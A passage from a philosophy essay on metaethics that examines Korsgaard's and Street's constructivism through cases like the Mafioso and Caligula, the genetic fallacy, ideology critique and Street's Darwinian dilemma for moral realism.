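Another response to the Mafioso case is to deny that endorsement is the source of moral authority. Bagnoli (2021) argues in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity* that Korsgaard conflates two strategies. One appeals to reflective endorsement, and the other to self-constitution, the idea that certain norms of rationality unify a person into an agent. Korsgaard seems to treat these as two ways of reaching the same result, but Bagnoli thinks they aren't.

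In Bagnoli's view, endorsement isn't enough for moral authority, because it doesn't filter out immoral proposals. It explains why a person finds an obligation compelling when she deliberates, but not why other people have a legitimate claim on her. Bagnoli gives the example of Harry Frankfurt, who also thinks people shape themselves by endorsing some of their desires and rejecting others, but doesn't think this commits anyone to morality. Endorsement isn't necessary either. If the norms that make someone an agent already include moral ones, they bind her without further approval.

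This removes the puzzle of how the Mafioso can have a real obligation that he is committed to rejecting. His endorsement explains why the code grips him, but it gives him no authority to kill. Bagnoli can also say, more easily than Korsgaard, that the murder is wrong mainly because of what it does to the shopkeeper, and that the damage to the murderer's own integrity is a further fact about it.

But the argument now depends entirely on self-constitution, which has to yield moral norms from the bare idea of an agent, against objections like Enoch's. Korsgaard's theory also gives less support to the view that standing by your values on reflection makes them correct, since endorsement can be sincere, careful and permanent without making anything right.

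Bagnoli's earlier article *The Mafioso Case* (2009) argues that immoralists aren't fully autonomous because they can't engage in the proper form of practical reflection, which requires relating to others as equals. This may well be true, but the Mafioso could still ask why reflection that leaves out the equality of shopkeepers is improper rather than merely immoral. Bagnoli's later paper offers a partial answer. A person who rehearses a discussion in his head mainly checks whether his own position is consistent, while real discussion brings in people who start from different values and concerns. So if the Mafioso has only talked his life over with himself and his friends, he has left out considerations that would be hard to ignore if he had to reach agreement with the shopkeeper's widow. But this doesn't show that he needs to reach agreement with her.

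### Until he dies

Suppose the Mafioso reconsiders his life every few years into old age and endorses it every time, so that his endorsement is as stable as anyone's. If stable endorsement made values correct, his code would be correct for him. None of the Kantian defences includes this claim. They all rely on what he would endorse if he finished reflecting, or on norms that apply to him whether he endorses them or not.

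His steadiness might not even be good evidence of how complete reflection would turn out. Velleman observes that the Mafioso's loyalty counts strongly against toying with the idea of leaving, because doing so is already a small betrayal. The code therefore discourages the thoughts that might undermine it. We should expect a man with such a code to go sixty years without serious doubt, whether or not the code could survive it. Velleman thinks the Mafioso might get out by pretending for a moment that he is only a human being with no commitments to the mob, though this would be irrational by the standards of his present commitments.

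The Kantian therefore needs a way to tell when reflection is complete that doesn't depend on whether it has arrived at morality. If that were the test, complete reflection would be guaranteed to lead the Mafioso to quit, but only because facts about morality determined which reflection counts as complete. A realist would accept that explanation, whereas constructivists want to explain facts about morality in terms of complete reflection.

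Korsgaard offers a better test. She says reflection has its own rule, which is to keep going until you reach an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. Since the Mafioso was reflecting, he ought to have followed this rule, and she thinks it would have led him to morality. The rule doesn't mention morality, so appealing to it isn't circular.

How much the test excludes depends on what "nothing further to ask" means. If it means the person has no more questions, the Mafioso may pass. He might say that his father lived this way and feel no need to go on. If it means that no further question would make sense, Korsgaard has to show that "Why does honour matter?" is a sensible question and "Why does my humanity matter?" isn't. To show this, she relies on the step to valuing one's own humanity, which Gibbard's warrior resists, so the test can't provide independent support for that step.

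The requirement to complete the reflection is also hard for everyone else to meet. A nurse who has stood by her work for forty years has probably never asked why her humanity matters. If Korsgaard is right, the nurse could keep her job after finishing this reflection, while the Mafioso would have to give up his, but neither could tell this from how long they have felt sure.

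## Can a perfectly coherent villain have correct values?

Korsgaard's case against the Mafioso depends on a commitment to humanity that he has never noticed. Street denies that he has this commitment. On her Humean view, valuing things binds you to some rules of consistency, but not to caring about anything in particular. If a villain has his facts right and all his values fit together, he makes no mistake in holding them, and he has the reasons he takes himself to have. Street knows that people find this hard to accept, but she accepts it because of her account of what valuing is.

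### What valuing commits you to

To value something, in Street's sense, is to take some fact as a reason for some response. A driver who values her safety takes ice on the road as a reason to slow down. Greif points out that Street uses "valuing" and "judging" interchangeably, so a person's standpoint includes what she cares about as well as what she thinks she ought to do.

Desires can conflict in a way that judgments about reasons can't. In *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a summary of Street's argument, John Danaher retells her example of a man who will die unless a surgeon removes his diseased leg. The man can want both to live and to keep his leg without error. But if he judges that he has conclusive reason to go on living, he can't also judge, while fully aware of the facts, that he has no reason at all to have the operation. Danaher concedes that the contrast depends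 on Street's treating desires as little more than passing whims.

Street thinks that valuing involves a rule of consistency as well as the means-end rule that Joe broke. Nobody who is thinking clearly can judge at the same time that he has a reason to do something and that he has no reason to do it.

Street adds that a person who makes a judgment is committed to its consequences, whether or not she has noticed them. A woman who judges that she must get to Rome at once has implicitly judged that she has a reason to board a plane if nothing else will get her there in time. If she denies that she has such a reason, she is mistaken by the standards of her own judgment.

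A judgment has to follow from the person's *other* judgments and the facts, so no judgment can support itself, and if a creature has only one value, that value is neither correct nor incorrect. Greif finds this puzzling. A man who values his life because he values his life may be reasoning in a circle, but he clearly does value it, so it is hard to see how the concept of valuing alone could rule out the circle.

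### A worked example

Suppose Nadia, an engineer, makes these four judgments:

1. I must keep my mother from spending her last years in fear.
2. I must pay off my debts before I am forty.
3. If I can't do both, my mother comes first.
4. I ought to take the job abroad.

Nadia's mother has dementia and panics unless Nadia is with her. Only the job abroad would pay off the debts in time, but it would keep Nadia away for most of the year.

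We can test the fourth judgment against the other three. The second supports it, because taking the job is a necessary means to paying off the debts. The first counts against it, because staying at home is a necessary means to keeping her mother from fear. The third settles the conflict in favour of staying. So Nadia's judgment that she ought to take the job is incorrect, and would be even if she had already signed the contract and felt sure she was right.

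Suppose only the third judgment changes, and Nadia thinks her debts come first. The facts and the rules are the same, but now she ought to take the job, and turning it down out of guilt would be a mistake.

On Street's theory, we can say that the second Nadia has her priorities wrong only if something else in her standpoint counts against them. That would be the case if she also thought that nobody deserves more from her than the woman who raised her.

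### When judgments collide

People often have no ranking to consult, and Street then appeals to how deeply they hold each judgment. In one of her examples, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, but the chilli contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Street thinks the judgment about her health takes priority because it is more deeply *hers*, in that it supports many of her other judgments and they support it.

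Greif doubts that this rule is part of what valuing is. If a smoker cares more about his health than about smoking, but reasons from the pleasure of smoking to the conclusion that he needn't live long, he may be valuing badly, but he is still valuing. So Street seems to need an extra assumption about which judgments deserve priority, the kind of assumption her theory was supposed to avoid. If Street gives up the rule, what a person ought to do may depend on which judgment they start from, and she agrees that there would then be no fact about what that person's reasons are.

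It isn't clear how to measure a value's depth. Greif describes a closeted lesbian whose orientation conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection and her moral disapproval of homosexuality. The value on the side of her orientation is strong, while the opposing values are each somewhat weaker. If a value's depth depends on how many other judgments support it, her religious values may well count as deeper, because her upbringing connected them to so much else in her life. Counting those connections would be a strange way to find out which values are most her own.

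Sometimes neither of two conflicting judgments is more deeply held than the other. Levy (2019), in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, imagines that you are in a café and judge both that you ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that you ought to have the salad rather than the soup. You are deeply confused and hold both views at once, rather than wavering between them. On Street's theory, people who contradict themselves this directly haven't made genuine judgments, so neither view gives you a reason. But the soup and the salad are both nourishing and cheap, and it seems obvious that you have some reason to order each of them.

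Street might appeal to your earlier judgment that you ought to have lunch, which is perfectly coherent. But neither dish is a necessary means to having lunch, so this judgment gives you a reason to have one or the other, but not a reason to have the soup or a reason to have the salad. To get a reason for each, Street needs the principle that you have a reason to take any *sufficient* means to what you ought to do. Levy objects that killing yourself is a sufficient means to ending your hunger. A defender can say that you do have a reason to kill yourself, but an extremely weak one. However, most people are deeply convinced that they have no such reason, and on Street's own account a conviction that deep should prevail.

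The café case isn't very damaging, since you could just pick something, and according to Danaher's summary, Street already allows that some choices rest on no reason. The same confusion is more serious when more is at stake. If relatives fighting over a dying man persuade him both that he must accept further treatment and that he must refuse it, Street's theory implies that he isn't merely unsure what to do but has no reason to choose either, unless something else in his standpoint settles the matter.

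### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The best-known test case for the Humean view is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, from Gibbard's review of Korsgaard's book. This Caligula aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs about his victims, knows exactly what their pain is like, and has no other values that conflict with this aim. Street accepts that such a person is possible and that he would have reason to torture people.

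If a perfectly coherent Caligula is making a mistake, he must be failing to meet some standard. His own judgments don't supply one. Korsgaard would look for such a standard in the nature of valuing, and a realist would look for it in independent moral facts. Street rejects both, so on her view nothing could make Caligula wrong about his reasons.

Street doesn't claim that Caligula's reasons would be reasons for us. On her theory, his reasons also don't depend on who is talking about him. If you say that Caligula has a reason to stop and someone else denies it, you are disagreeing about the same thing, and Caligula's standpoint settles who is right. Greif explains that Street chose this version to make room for such disagreements. But it also means that "Caligula has no reason to torture anyone" is false, though most people would say it without hesitation. We can still truly say that *we*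 have reason to stop him, lock him up, and warn his neighbours, because our standpoints settle what we have reason to do, but he would not be making a mistake in resisting us.

The other famous case comes from Derek Parfit, a realist about reasons. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no theory about Tuesdays, and he knows the agony will be his own. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational. Street defended the man in her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference".

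A man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is harder to picture than he seems. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out a version that Street distinguished, in which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. Street notes that his earlier selves are effectively at war with his Tuesday self and plot against it. A lot of what seems irrational about him may come from this conflict. Suppose instead that he remains indifferent all through Tuesday and doesn't mind the operation as it happens. He is now very strange, but it is less obvious that he is making a mistake, or even that he is in agony, since minding a pain seems to be part of what makes it agonizing.

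Fully imagining these characters' states of mind helps Street more with the Tuesday man than with Caligula. If the Tuesday man really doesn't mind his pain on Tuesdays, perhaps nobody gets hurt. But Caligula's victims do mind, and imagining his state of mind more fully doesn't answer our objection, which was to what he does to them.

### Contingency and love

Street doesn't expect to meet either of these people. She thinks people mostly share reasons because they share a human nature, which is widespread but could have been different. Cruel people in real life usually also want affection or respect, and they tend to have false beliefs about the people they hurt, so their own standpoints often count against their cruelty. Danaher suggests that a Humean can dismiss Caligula as a product of an unrealistic philosophical game, and that critics need to find a real person like him. One of Danaher's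 readers replies that psychopaths are like Caligula.

But the coherence of Gibbard's Caligula would be rare in anyone, psychopath or not, and the problem for the Humean doesn't depend on it. The second Nadia isn't a monster. A landlord who knows exactly what an eviction will do to a family, and who cares a little about them and a lot about his profit, may have no hidden inconsistency either. Such people are common, so Street can't treat coherent agents whom most people would consider wrong as merely imaginary.

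Street also argues that the contingency of our values shouldn't weaken our commitment to them. A woman may have met her husband only because she missed a bus, and would otherwise have married someone else. She can know this and love him no less. Similarly, Street thinks we can recognize that we would have had no moral commitments if we had started with very different values, and still be as committed to morality as before.

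In a 2012 paper, Michael Bratman objected that this comparison confuses how strongly love drives us with its authority over us. A man who loves someone who treats him terribly may find it impossible to leave, but he can still ask whether his love gives him good reason to stay. The comparison shows that an attachment can psychologically survive the knowledge that it is contingent, but not that it deserves to survive.

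Street can reply that the man's love gives him reason to stay if it withstands scrutiny from the rest of his standpoint, and that the missed bus doesn't by itself count against a love that does. This seems right, but love and morality differ in another way. A husband doesn't think that strangers are mistaken when they fail to love his wife, whereas people do think that Caligula is mistaken when he fails to care about his victims. The comparison with love might reassure someone who worries that her morality will fade once she sees where it came from, but it gives her no grounds for thinking that her morality applies to Caligula.

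### Attempted repairs

Several philosophers have tried to keep the Humean starting point while avoiding the conclusion about Caligula. James Lenman combines constructivism with expressivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia* presents his view, deliberation with others, in a community of selves that lasts through time, rules out torture for fun. To deliberate at all, a person must integrate her commitments over the years and justify herself to other people on terms that respect their freedom and equality. Caligula's failure is then political, a failure to live with others on those terms, and his private reflection may have no flaw.

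Lenman explains better than Street does why we object to Caligula on his victims' behalf. His explanation depends on building freedom and equality into the procedure. He acknowledges this, since he sees constructivism as a moral theory that can't serve as a complete metaethics. But a Caligula who doesn't care about justifying himself to anyone can admit that he has left the community and ask why he should mind.

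Julia Driver (2017) and Dale Dorsey (2018) appeal to human sociability instead. Driver argues that social creatures feel pressure to correct their private sympathies by general rules, so their standpoint already includes a way of noticing that they have gone wrong. Dorsey holds that our shared evaluative nature gives people their reasons, and that an immoralist's mistake is being socially dysfunctional and self-defeating. The real Caligula, whose own guards murdered him, fits this diagnosis fairly well. But other cruel rulers had loyal courts and died of natural causes, and a person can be cruel to outsiders and very sociable at home, as Cohen's Mafioso is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* adds that even if sympathy does push social animals towards general rules, Driver still has to explain why they ought to follow those rules.

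Street later looked for more common ground. *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016) starts from the fact that each of us will eventually lose everyone and everything we love, and asks whether anyone can live in full awareness of this without anxiety, depression or denial. If every agent faced this problem, and an ethical way of living were the best or only solution, ethics would be objective without any mysterious facts. Street sketches a solution that draws on Buddhism. A person learns to identify with pure awareness, a point of view that all conscious beings share and that loss doesn't affect, and from there responds to others with compassion. This ethics doesn't speak of obligation, or of right and wrong.

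The proposal is attractive partly because it offers Caligula something he might want. But it works only if loss is a problem for every possible agent, and Street's own examples make this doubtful. The creature that values only its death isn't afraid of losing anything. Caligula might dread the day when he runs out of victims, but it isn't clear that he should prefer compassion to enjoying himself while he can. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* adds that such an impersonal standpoint may leave a person alienated from her own life, including the attachments that made loss a problem.

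Street has also claimed that at least one conclusion, constructivism itself, follows from every possible standpoint. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, argues that she can't consistently say this, because she thinks that reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint. He imagines Shannon, who accepts whatever the evidence makes likely unless the conclusion would leave her severely depressed. One step of Street's argument against realism requires realists to accept that, on their view, most of our value judgments are probably mistaken. Accepting this would leave Shannon severely depressed, so the argument doesn't work from her standpoint. Guardo doesn't think this matters much in practice, because actual realists do accept the standards of evidence that Street relies on. Street gives the same reassurance about Caligula. Actual people share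 enough for the theory to give familiar results, but nothing guarantees that they always will.

### Whose standpoint counts?

Street's definition ties a person's reasons to "her" other judgments without specifying when she holds them. This matters only when a person's standpoint changes, sometimes a great deal, because her earlier and later standpoints may then support opposite conclusions about the same act.

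Gary Jaeger argued in 2015 that Humean constructivists can't account for the reasons people discover only after their values have changed. Greif develops the problem with the case of a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined. His regret seems to involve the thought that he had conclusive reason not to join. Street can agree with him if he joined because of false beliefs about black people, or if he was never a racist at heart and was suppressing his kindness and belief in equality. But if he knew the facts and racism fitted everything else he valued, then on Street's view he had no conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan, and his regret is a mistake. A constructivist could reply that his regret really shows what he values now, but that isn't how regret feels.

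Greif goes too far in concluding that people whose values will change radically can't correctly judge whether to become their future selves, and so can't set themselves long-term goals about who to be. If a boy deciding whether to join a gang hates cruelty and can see that the gang would make him cruel, he has a reason today to stay away. But on Street's theory, he can't truly say that the cruel man he might become would have a reason to repent.

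Changes of this kind can also start from a mistake. Greif imagines someone who begins with five judgments, wrongly concludes that two of them are incorrect, and replaces them with a new one, so that quite different reasons follow from the judgments that remain. Suppose that Nadia, who put her mother first, misreads a book about self-reliance, decides that she can't consistently put her mother first, and comes to think that her debts matter more. If her remaining judgments still imply the old ranking, then it is still correct, though she no longer sees that. But if the ranking was one of her basic values, her remaining judgments don't imply it, and her mistake has made it correct for her to take the job.

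Someone else could bring this about deliberately. Suppose Nadia's brother guaranteed her loans and wants them repaid. He tells her no lies, but all winter he mocks her devotion, changes the subject whenever she mentions their mother, and praises people who put their own lives in order. By spring Nadia puts her debts first, and she stands by this whenever she thinks it over. If he had lied to her, for example by saying that their mother no longer notices who is in the room, the facts would still count against her new ranking.

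On the most natural reading of Street's definition, a person's standpoint at a given time determines what she has reason to do then. In the autumn Nadia has good reason to avoid her brother, and in the spring she has no reason to wish she had avoided him. The two Nadias conflict, like the Monday and Tuesday selves of Parfit's man, and neither has the authority to overrule the other. This reading at least allows the first Nadia to call her brother a threat. It gives the second Nadia no grounds for complaint, although she is the one who will act.

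We could give one standpoint authority over the other. If the earlier one always has authority, Nadia still ought to stay with her mother, but the former Klansman still ought to be in the Klan. If the later one always does, the Klansman was right to leave, but anyone who changes Nadia's values also changes what she ought to do. We could count only what a person's earlier and later standpoints share, but the two Nadias don't share the ranking in dispute. Lenman would ask the two Nadias to deliberate together, and perhaps they would agree that mockery is no way to settle anything. But the young Klansman might make the same complaint if he changed because of the contempt of people he had come to admire.

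Asking whether the person would have welcomed the change in advance doesn't help either, since the young Klansman and Nadia in the autumn would both have fought it. Most people think that the Klansman changed for the better and Nadia for the worse, or that he changed because he came to see something, while she changed because her brother wore her down. Street's definition refers only to a person's judgments, the facts and the rules of valuing, so a constructivist who wants to use either difference has to derive it from the person's own standpoint or add it to the theory.

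## When does the origin of a value discredit it?

Nadia's brother wore her down until she put her debts before their mother, and on the Humean view her new ranking may now be correct for her. Most people would find a value with this history suspect, but judging a view by its history rather than its merits is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of how it arose. According to Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. Srinivasan's main example comes from the ancient Greek thinker Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. He was suggesting that the Greeks gave their gods human form only because they were human themselves. His remark makes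 Greek theology seem less credible, but the gods could have had human form anyway.

Governments can also attack ideas because of their origins. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who lost his post in Berlin in 1933, distinguished how someone arrived at a theory from whether it is justified. Srinivasan thinks he was probably responding to the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, for their Jewish origin.

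Origins can still matter. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The pill would have given you this belief whatever grew there, so you no longer have any reason to hold it. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia.

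### Three ways an origin can count against a value

The pill matters because it had no connection with trees. Other origins trouble us for other reasons. The way someone came to hold a value may discredit it because

- she would have held it whether or not it was correct;
- she would give it up if she learned how she got it; or
- somebody wronged her in bringing her to hold it.

Whether someone was wronged in acquiring a value is a separate question from whether its origin discredits it. A cruel teacher may beat a boy until he practises the piano, and thirty years later the man may love music, know exactly how he came to love it, and be glad. The teacher wronged him, but he doesn't want to give music up. In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, Schechter mentions a person who wants to dance like a chicken and then learns that a party entertainer hypnotized him. If he volunteered for the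 act, perhaps nobody wronged him, but the desire will probably seem silly to him at once. In another of Schechter's cases, a philosopher learns that she holds some of her views because she trained at one university rather than an equally good one. If a coin toss decided where she went, luck seems to have given her those views, yet she may keep them because she still finds the arguments convincing.

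Most beliefs have some causes unrelated to their truth, and this usually doesn't discredit them. Schechter once looked in his fridge because he was hungry and noticed that the bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but that doesn't discredit his belief, because he saw the bulb. He concludes that a belief is discredited when the believer loses any satisfying explanation of how they got it right. Suppose an eminent astrobiologist tells you about Jupiter's moon Europa. You can explain why your beliefs about Europa would be true, because an expert passed on what experts know. If you then learn that this expert misleads people outside science for fun, you lose that explanation. A false rumour to that effect would shake your beliefs just as much, so a belief can be discredited even if it doesn't have the bad origin its holder attributes to it.

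Getting a belief right means believing something true, but it is less clear what getting it right would mean for a desire for something for its own sake. Schechter notes that philosophers who follow Hume may say it means nothing, in which case no discovery about where such a desire came from could make it less rational. He doubts this, because someone who devoted years to building the fourth-largest ball of twine on the East Coast and keeping it fourth, just because he wanted to, would strike most of us as irrational. Schechter tentatively suggests that a desire of this kind is acceptable only if it is authentically due to the person or the person has ratified it.

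### Can we show that a moral view is unreliable?

In the Europa case, you could check the belief by asking another astronomer. *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* (Leffler 2023) gives the example of someone who was taught as a child that the howling at midnight is a ghost. He can go outside and find that it is the wind. If moral truths have no effects on the world, as some realists think, nobody can run this kind of check on the moral beliefs they were brought up with.

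Srinivasan imagines a critic who says she is a feminist only because leftists educated her. With different teachers she would have believed something else, so her way of forming beliefs could easily have given her false ones. She replies that she doesn't believe whatever her teachers taught her. She reflects on the experiences of women, including her own, with the help of feminist theory, and people with patriarchal beliefs use a worse method. The critic will say that her method looks better only to someone who already accepts feminism. But his description of her method, as believing what she was taught, is no more neutral, because he chose it on the assumption that her beliefs aren't knowledge. Srinivasan thinks nobody can settle which description is right without taking a side on feminism.

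The critic might rely on the principle that knowledge requires a method that couldn't easily have led to error. But Srinivasan observes that philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are much more likely to believe this principle. If an accident of education discredits feminism, it seems to discredit the principle too.

Srinivasan thinks the critic still achieves something. He shows the feminist that if she knows feminism is right, she has been lucky in her history, and other people who are just as sincere and intelligent have not. Some people find this thought arrogant. Srinivasan replies that it depends on who is thinking it, since a worker may really be better placed than a factory owner to notice exploitation. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who has already lost confidence in her view, because she can no longer use that view to show that she was lucky.

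The argument from unreliability is strongest where we can check a belief in some other way, and weakest in disputes about basic values, where people most often want to use it.

### Ideology critique

Ideology critique means criticizing beliefs or values by showing that they are false, serve domination, or came from it. It goes back to Karl Marx, and the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, developed it in the twentieth century. Critics who call an outlook ideological may be objecting to its content, its function, or its origin, a distinction Raymond Geuss drew in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981).

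A British example shows how the three differ. In 1889 the magazine *The Nineteenth Century* published an appeal against giving women the vote in parliamentary elections, organized by the novelist Mary Ward and signed by more than a hundred women. They welcomed women's work in local government and on school boards, but argued that women's physical constitution and the lasting difference between men's and women's work set a limit to emancipation. Twenty years earlier, in *The Subjection of Women*, John Stuart Mill had argued that the so-called nature of women was artificial. He said girls learned from their earliest years that their ideal character was the opposite of a man's, and that they should submit and live for others.

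A critic of the *content* would say that the signatories mistook the exclusion of women from Parliament, which was a product of law and custom, for a fact of biology. Geuss treats this confusion of social facts with natural ones as a typical fault of ideologies. The criticism requires evidence about what women can do, but no knowledge of how the signatories came by their opinion.

A critic of the *function* would say the belief helped men keep their monopoly on making national laws. Srinivasan thinks analytic philosophers have paid too little attention to this kind of criticism. On her reading, Friedrich Nietzsche cared less about whether Christian morality was true than about its effect, which he thought was to hold back exceptional people. The historian Samuel Moyn argues that talk of human rights spread partly because it let powerful states intervene abroad and tolerate great inequality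 while seeming to serve justice. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame love or mercy for failing to transform the world. Srinivasan answers that Moyn is explaining why the language of human rights has done so well, not blaming an ideal for failing.

Her answer defends Moyn's history, but an outlook can serve domination and still be true. For example, the belief that the army will shoot people who revolt may keep them at home, which helps their rulers, and the belief may be correct. Tommie Shelby, a philosopher who writes on race, therefore counts beliefs as ideological only if they support oppression through some defect in the beliefs themselves.

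A critic of the *origin* would say that the signatories learned their place from fathers, clergymen and teachers in a society that men ran. Geuss asks how this criticism avoids the genetic fallacy. One of his answers is that people could not go on holding some outlooks if they knew their real motives for holding them. They would reject the origin of such an outlook on learning it, but that origin need not make the outlook false.

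This criticism has mixed success against the women who signed the 1889 appeal against women's suffrage. Beatrice Potter, later famous as the social reformer Beatrice Webb, signed it and publicly withdrew her support years later. She explained her earlier opposition by saying that she had never suffered from the disabilities associated with her sex. Once she saw that her good fortune had shaped her opinion, she thought the opinion was badly founded. Mary Ward went on campaigning against votes for women for decades, even though Mill's argument was famous. If a bad origin discredits an outlook only for those who would reject it on learning its origin, Potter's view was discredited and Ward's may not have been, although both women had learned their views in much the same society.

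### Williams's critical theory test

We could look at who had the power instead of relying on Ward's reaction. Bernard Williams, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), starts from the claim that might doesn't make right. A state that claims authority over people owes them a justification for its power beyond its ability to coerce them. Coercion can drill people into accepting coercion, so their acceptance, which states often cite, may not justify the state's power. Williams therefore endorses what he calls the critical theory principle, on which people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power that needs justifying produced the acceptance.

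We ignore a reference that a job applicant wrote for himself because, even if he is excellent, the letter gives us no reason to think so. In the same way, a ruler whose schools taught everyone to revere him may rule well, but we can't count the reverence in his favour. So the principle doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, since it removes one piece of support for a regime without implying that the regime is bad.

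Williams thinks the principle is sound but hard to apply, because it is hard to say when power has "produced" acceptance. Denmark requires children to get an education, its schools teach them that parliamentary democracy is legitimate, and most Danes grow up accepting the state. If this is enough for the state to have produced their acceptance, no modern state could cite its citizens' acceptance to justify itself. We could say instead that a state produces acceptance only when it suppresses the alternatives, by censoring books or punishing dissenters. But by that standard power did not produce Ward's views in 1889, since she could read Mill whenever she liked and nobody would have jailed her for agreeing with him.

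Another approach is to ask what people would think in other circumstances. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, warns that the disposition to accept a regime may be a product of its power. He reports that Williams tries to meet this danger by asking whether the ruled would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. The answer depends on what we imagine in place of the force. Everyone grows up under some power, and a Dane who had grown up without any state would be a very different person. In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams used a form of the test that needs less imagination, asking whether people would give up their belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. This leaves their upbringing unchanged and adds only the knowledge. But the result again depends on their reactions, and a subject who thinks that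 a good ruler ought to form his people's minds might be grateful to learn how thoroughly his own ruler had done so.

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that the test doesn't fit the rest of Williams's theory, where the important distinction is between ruling people and dominating them. The test concerns whether beliefs would survive reflection, and people's beliefs may fail it even if nobody dominates them. For example, villagers might obey a mild and fair council because of a legend about its founding that the council teaches in the village school. If they learned how the legend began, they might lose their respect for the council.

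Williams thinks some cases are easy. When people justify the disadvantages of one race or sex, he argues, their justifications are either false or irrelevant by everyone's standards. It is obvious why the people on top accept them, and power readily explains why the people underneath do. Much of this argument depends on the justifications being bad. Once we know that nothing supports a belief, we need some other explanation of why people hold it, and power is a natural candidate. We can't take that step while we are still arguing about whether the belief is right.

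He is more cautious about present-day societies where most people accept subordinate roles for women without protest. He thinks we should ask how far their acceptance reflects the power relations between men and women. To the extent that belief in these roles is a device for keeping the stronger group on top, we may see the arrangement as a violation of human rights. Otherwise we may see men and women as caught up together in an unsound set of beliefs. We can still criticize the arrangement then, but we should be slower to call it a human rights violation.

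### The Darwinian dilemma

Natural selection, like human power, shapes values without regard to whether they are right. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that it has done so on an enormous scale, and that this is a problem for realists.

People nearly everywhere judge that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who help them. Street points out that we would expect natural selection to favour these tendencies, since a creature attracted to danger or inclined to attack its own offspring would leave few descendants. She thinks selection acted on simple impulses that we share with other animals, rather than on finished moral opinions, and that these impulses influenced the judgments people later formed by reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often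 feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and our considered morality would probably look very different. Street admits that the biology is partly speculative, but her argument needs only its broad outline.

The realist has to decide whether there is any relation between his independent moral truths and the selective pressures that shaped our judgments.

Suppose the realist says that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the moral truths he takes to be independent of us. Then our values could match those truths only by luck, and most of our moral judgments are probably wrong. The realist may answer that we can correct our values through reflection. Street replies that we can test a value only against other values, so if evolution has distorted them all, reflection relies on the same distorted values it is meant to correct.

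A moral realist might say that evolution tracked the moral truth. Parfit suggested that, just as cheetahs evolved for speed, perhaps we evolved to respond to reasons because doing so helped our ancestors survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one, on which our moral feelings evolved because they prompted useful responses, much as a reflex makes you pull your hand away from a hot stove. For example, the feeling that you should help someone who has helped you was useful because it led our ancestors to cooperate, whether or not the feeling was correct. Street thinks this explanation is simpler, because it doesn't need independent moral truths. She also thinks it is clearer and more informative about why we have these judgments and not others.

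Realists have defended both options. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the idea of tracking moral truth is less implausible than most people assume, because the three main objections to it fail. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) argues that the realist can accept one horn of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true, and the other if it is false. If this is right, Darwin adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced about moral knowledge. Guardo, who is sympathetic to Street, notes a gap in her treatment of the first option. Knowing almost nothing about what we have reason to do would be very unwelcome, but it isn't clear why that should be evidence that we know more.

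Even if Street's evolutionary argument against realism works, natural selection may not be essential to it. Schechter thinks realists' underlying problem is that they have no explanation of why our moral judgments would be reliable, and that the evolutionary story only makes this vivid. Leffler thinks social, cultural and psychological influences explain more about our moral attitudes than evolution does, since those attitudes have changed over time. He uses these influences to build a similar dilemma for realists who believe in moral facts that have no effects. Street agrees that her argument applies to any cause that has shaped enough of our values, provided that scientists can explain its influence without mentioning moral truths.

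### What constructivism gives up

Street thinks the constructivist escapes the dilemma. On her view, evolution didn't have to lead us to an existing moral truth, because there was none until creatures valued things. Selection and many other causes gave us the values from which our scrutiny starts. So it is no coincidence that breaking a bone is bad and that evolution led us to think so. Truths about value depend on our attitudes "however we originally came to have them".

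Dale and Saad explain the escape with a comparison to etiquette. Nobody worries that a strange history has made us all wrong about whether to shake hands, because our attitudes determine what good manners are. If our history had been different, our attitudes and manners would have been different, and we would have been right about those manners too.

A realist can object that a person would have held a basic value whether or not it was correct, but he then has to explain why the same isn't true of his own basic values. A constructivist doesn't have to explain this, but she also can't raise the objection against anyone's basic values, because she doesn't think there is a separate truth that those values could fail to match.

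Street says that something must change when we become aware of outside influences on our judgments. In her argument, we change our view of what value is, giving up realism but keeping most of our values. This might seem a good exchange when the influence is natural selection. But Street also includes social and historical causes among the things that gave us our values, and a tyrant's schools are a social cause. A realist who learned that these schools had taught him to revere the tyrant would have to ask whether they tended to teach the truth at all. If he followed Street's advice, he could become a constructivist and go on revering the tyrant.

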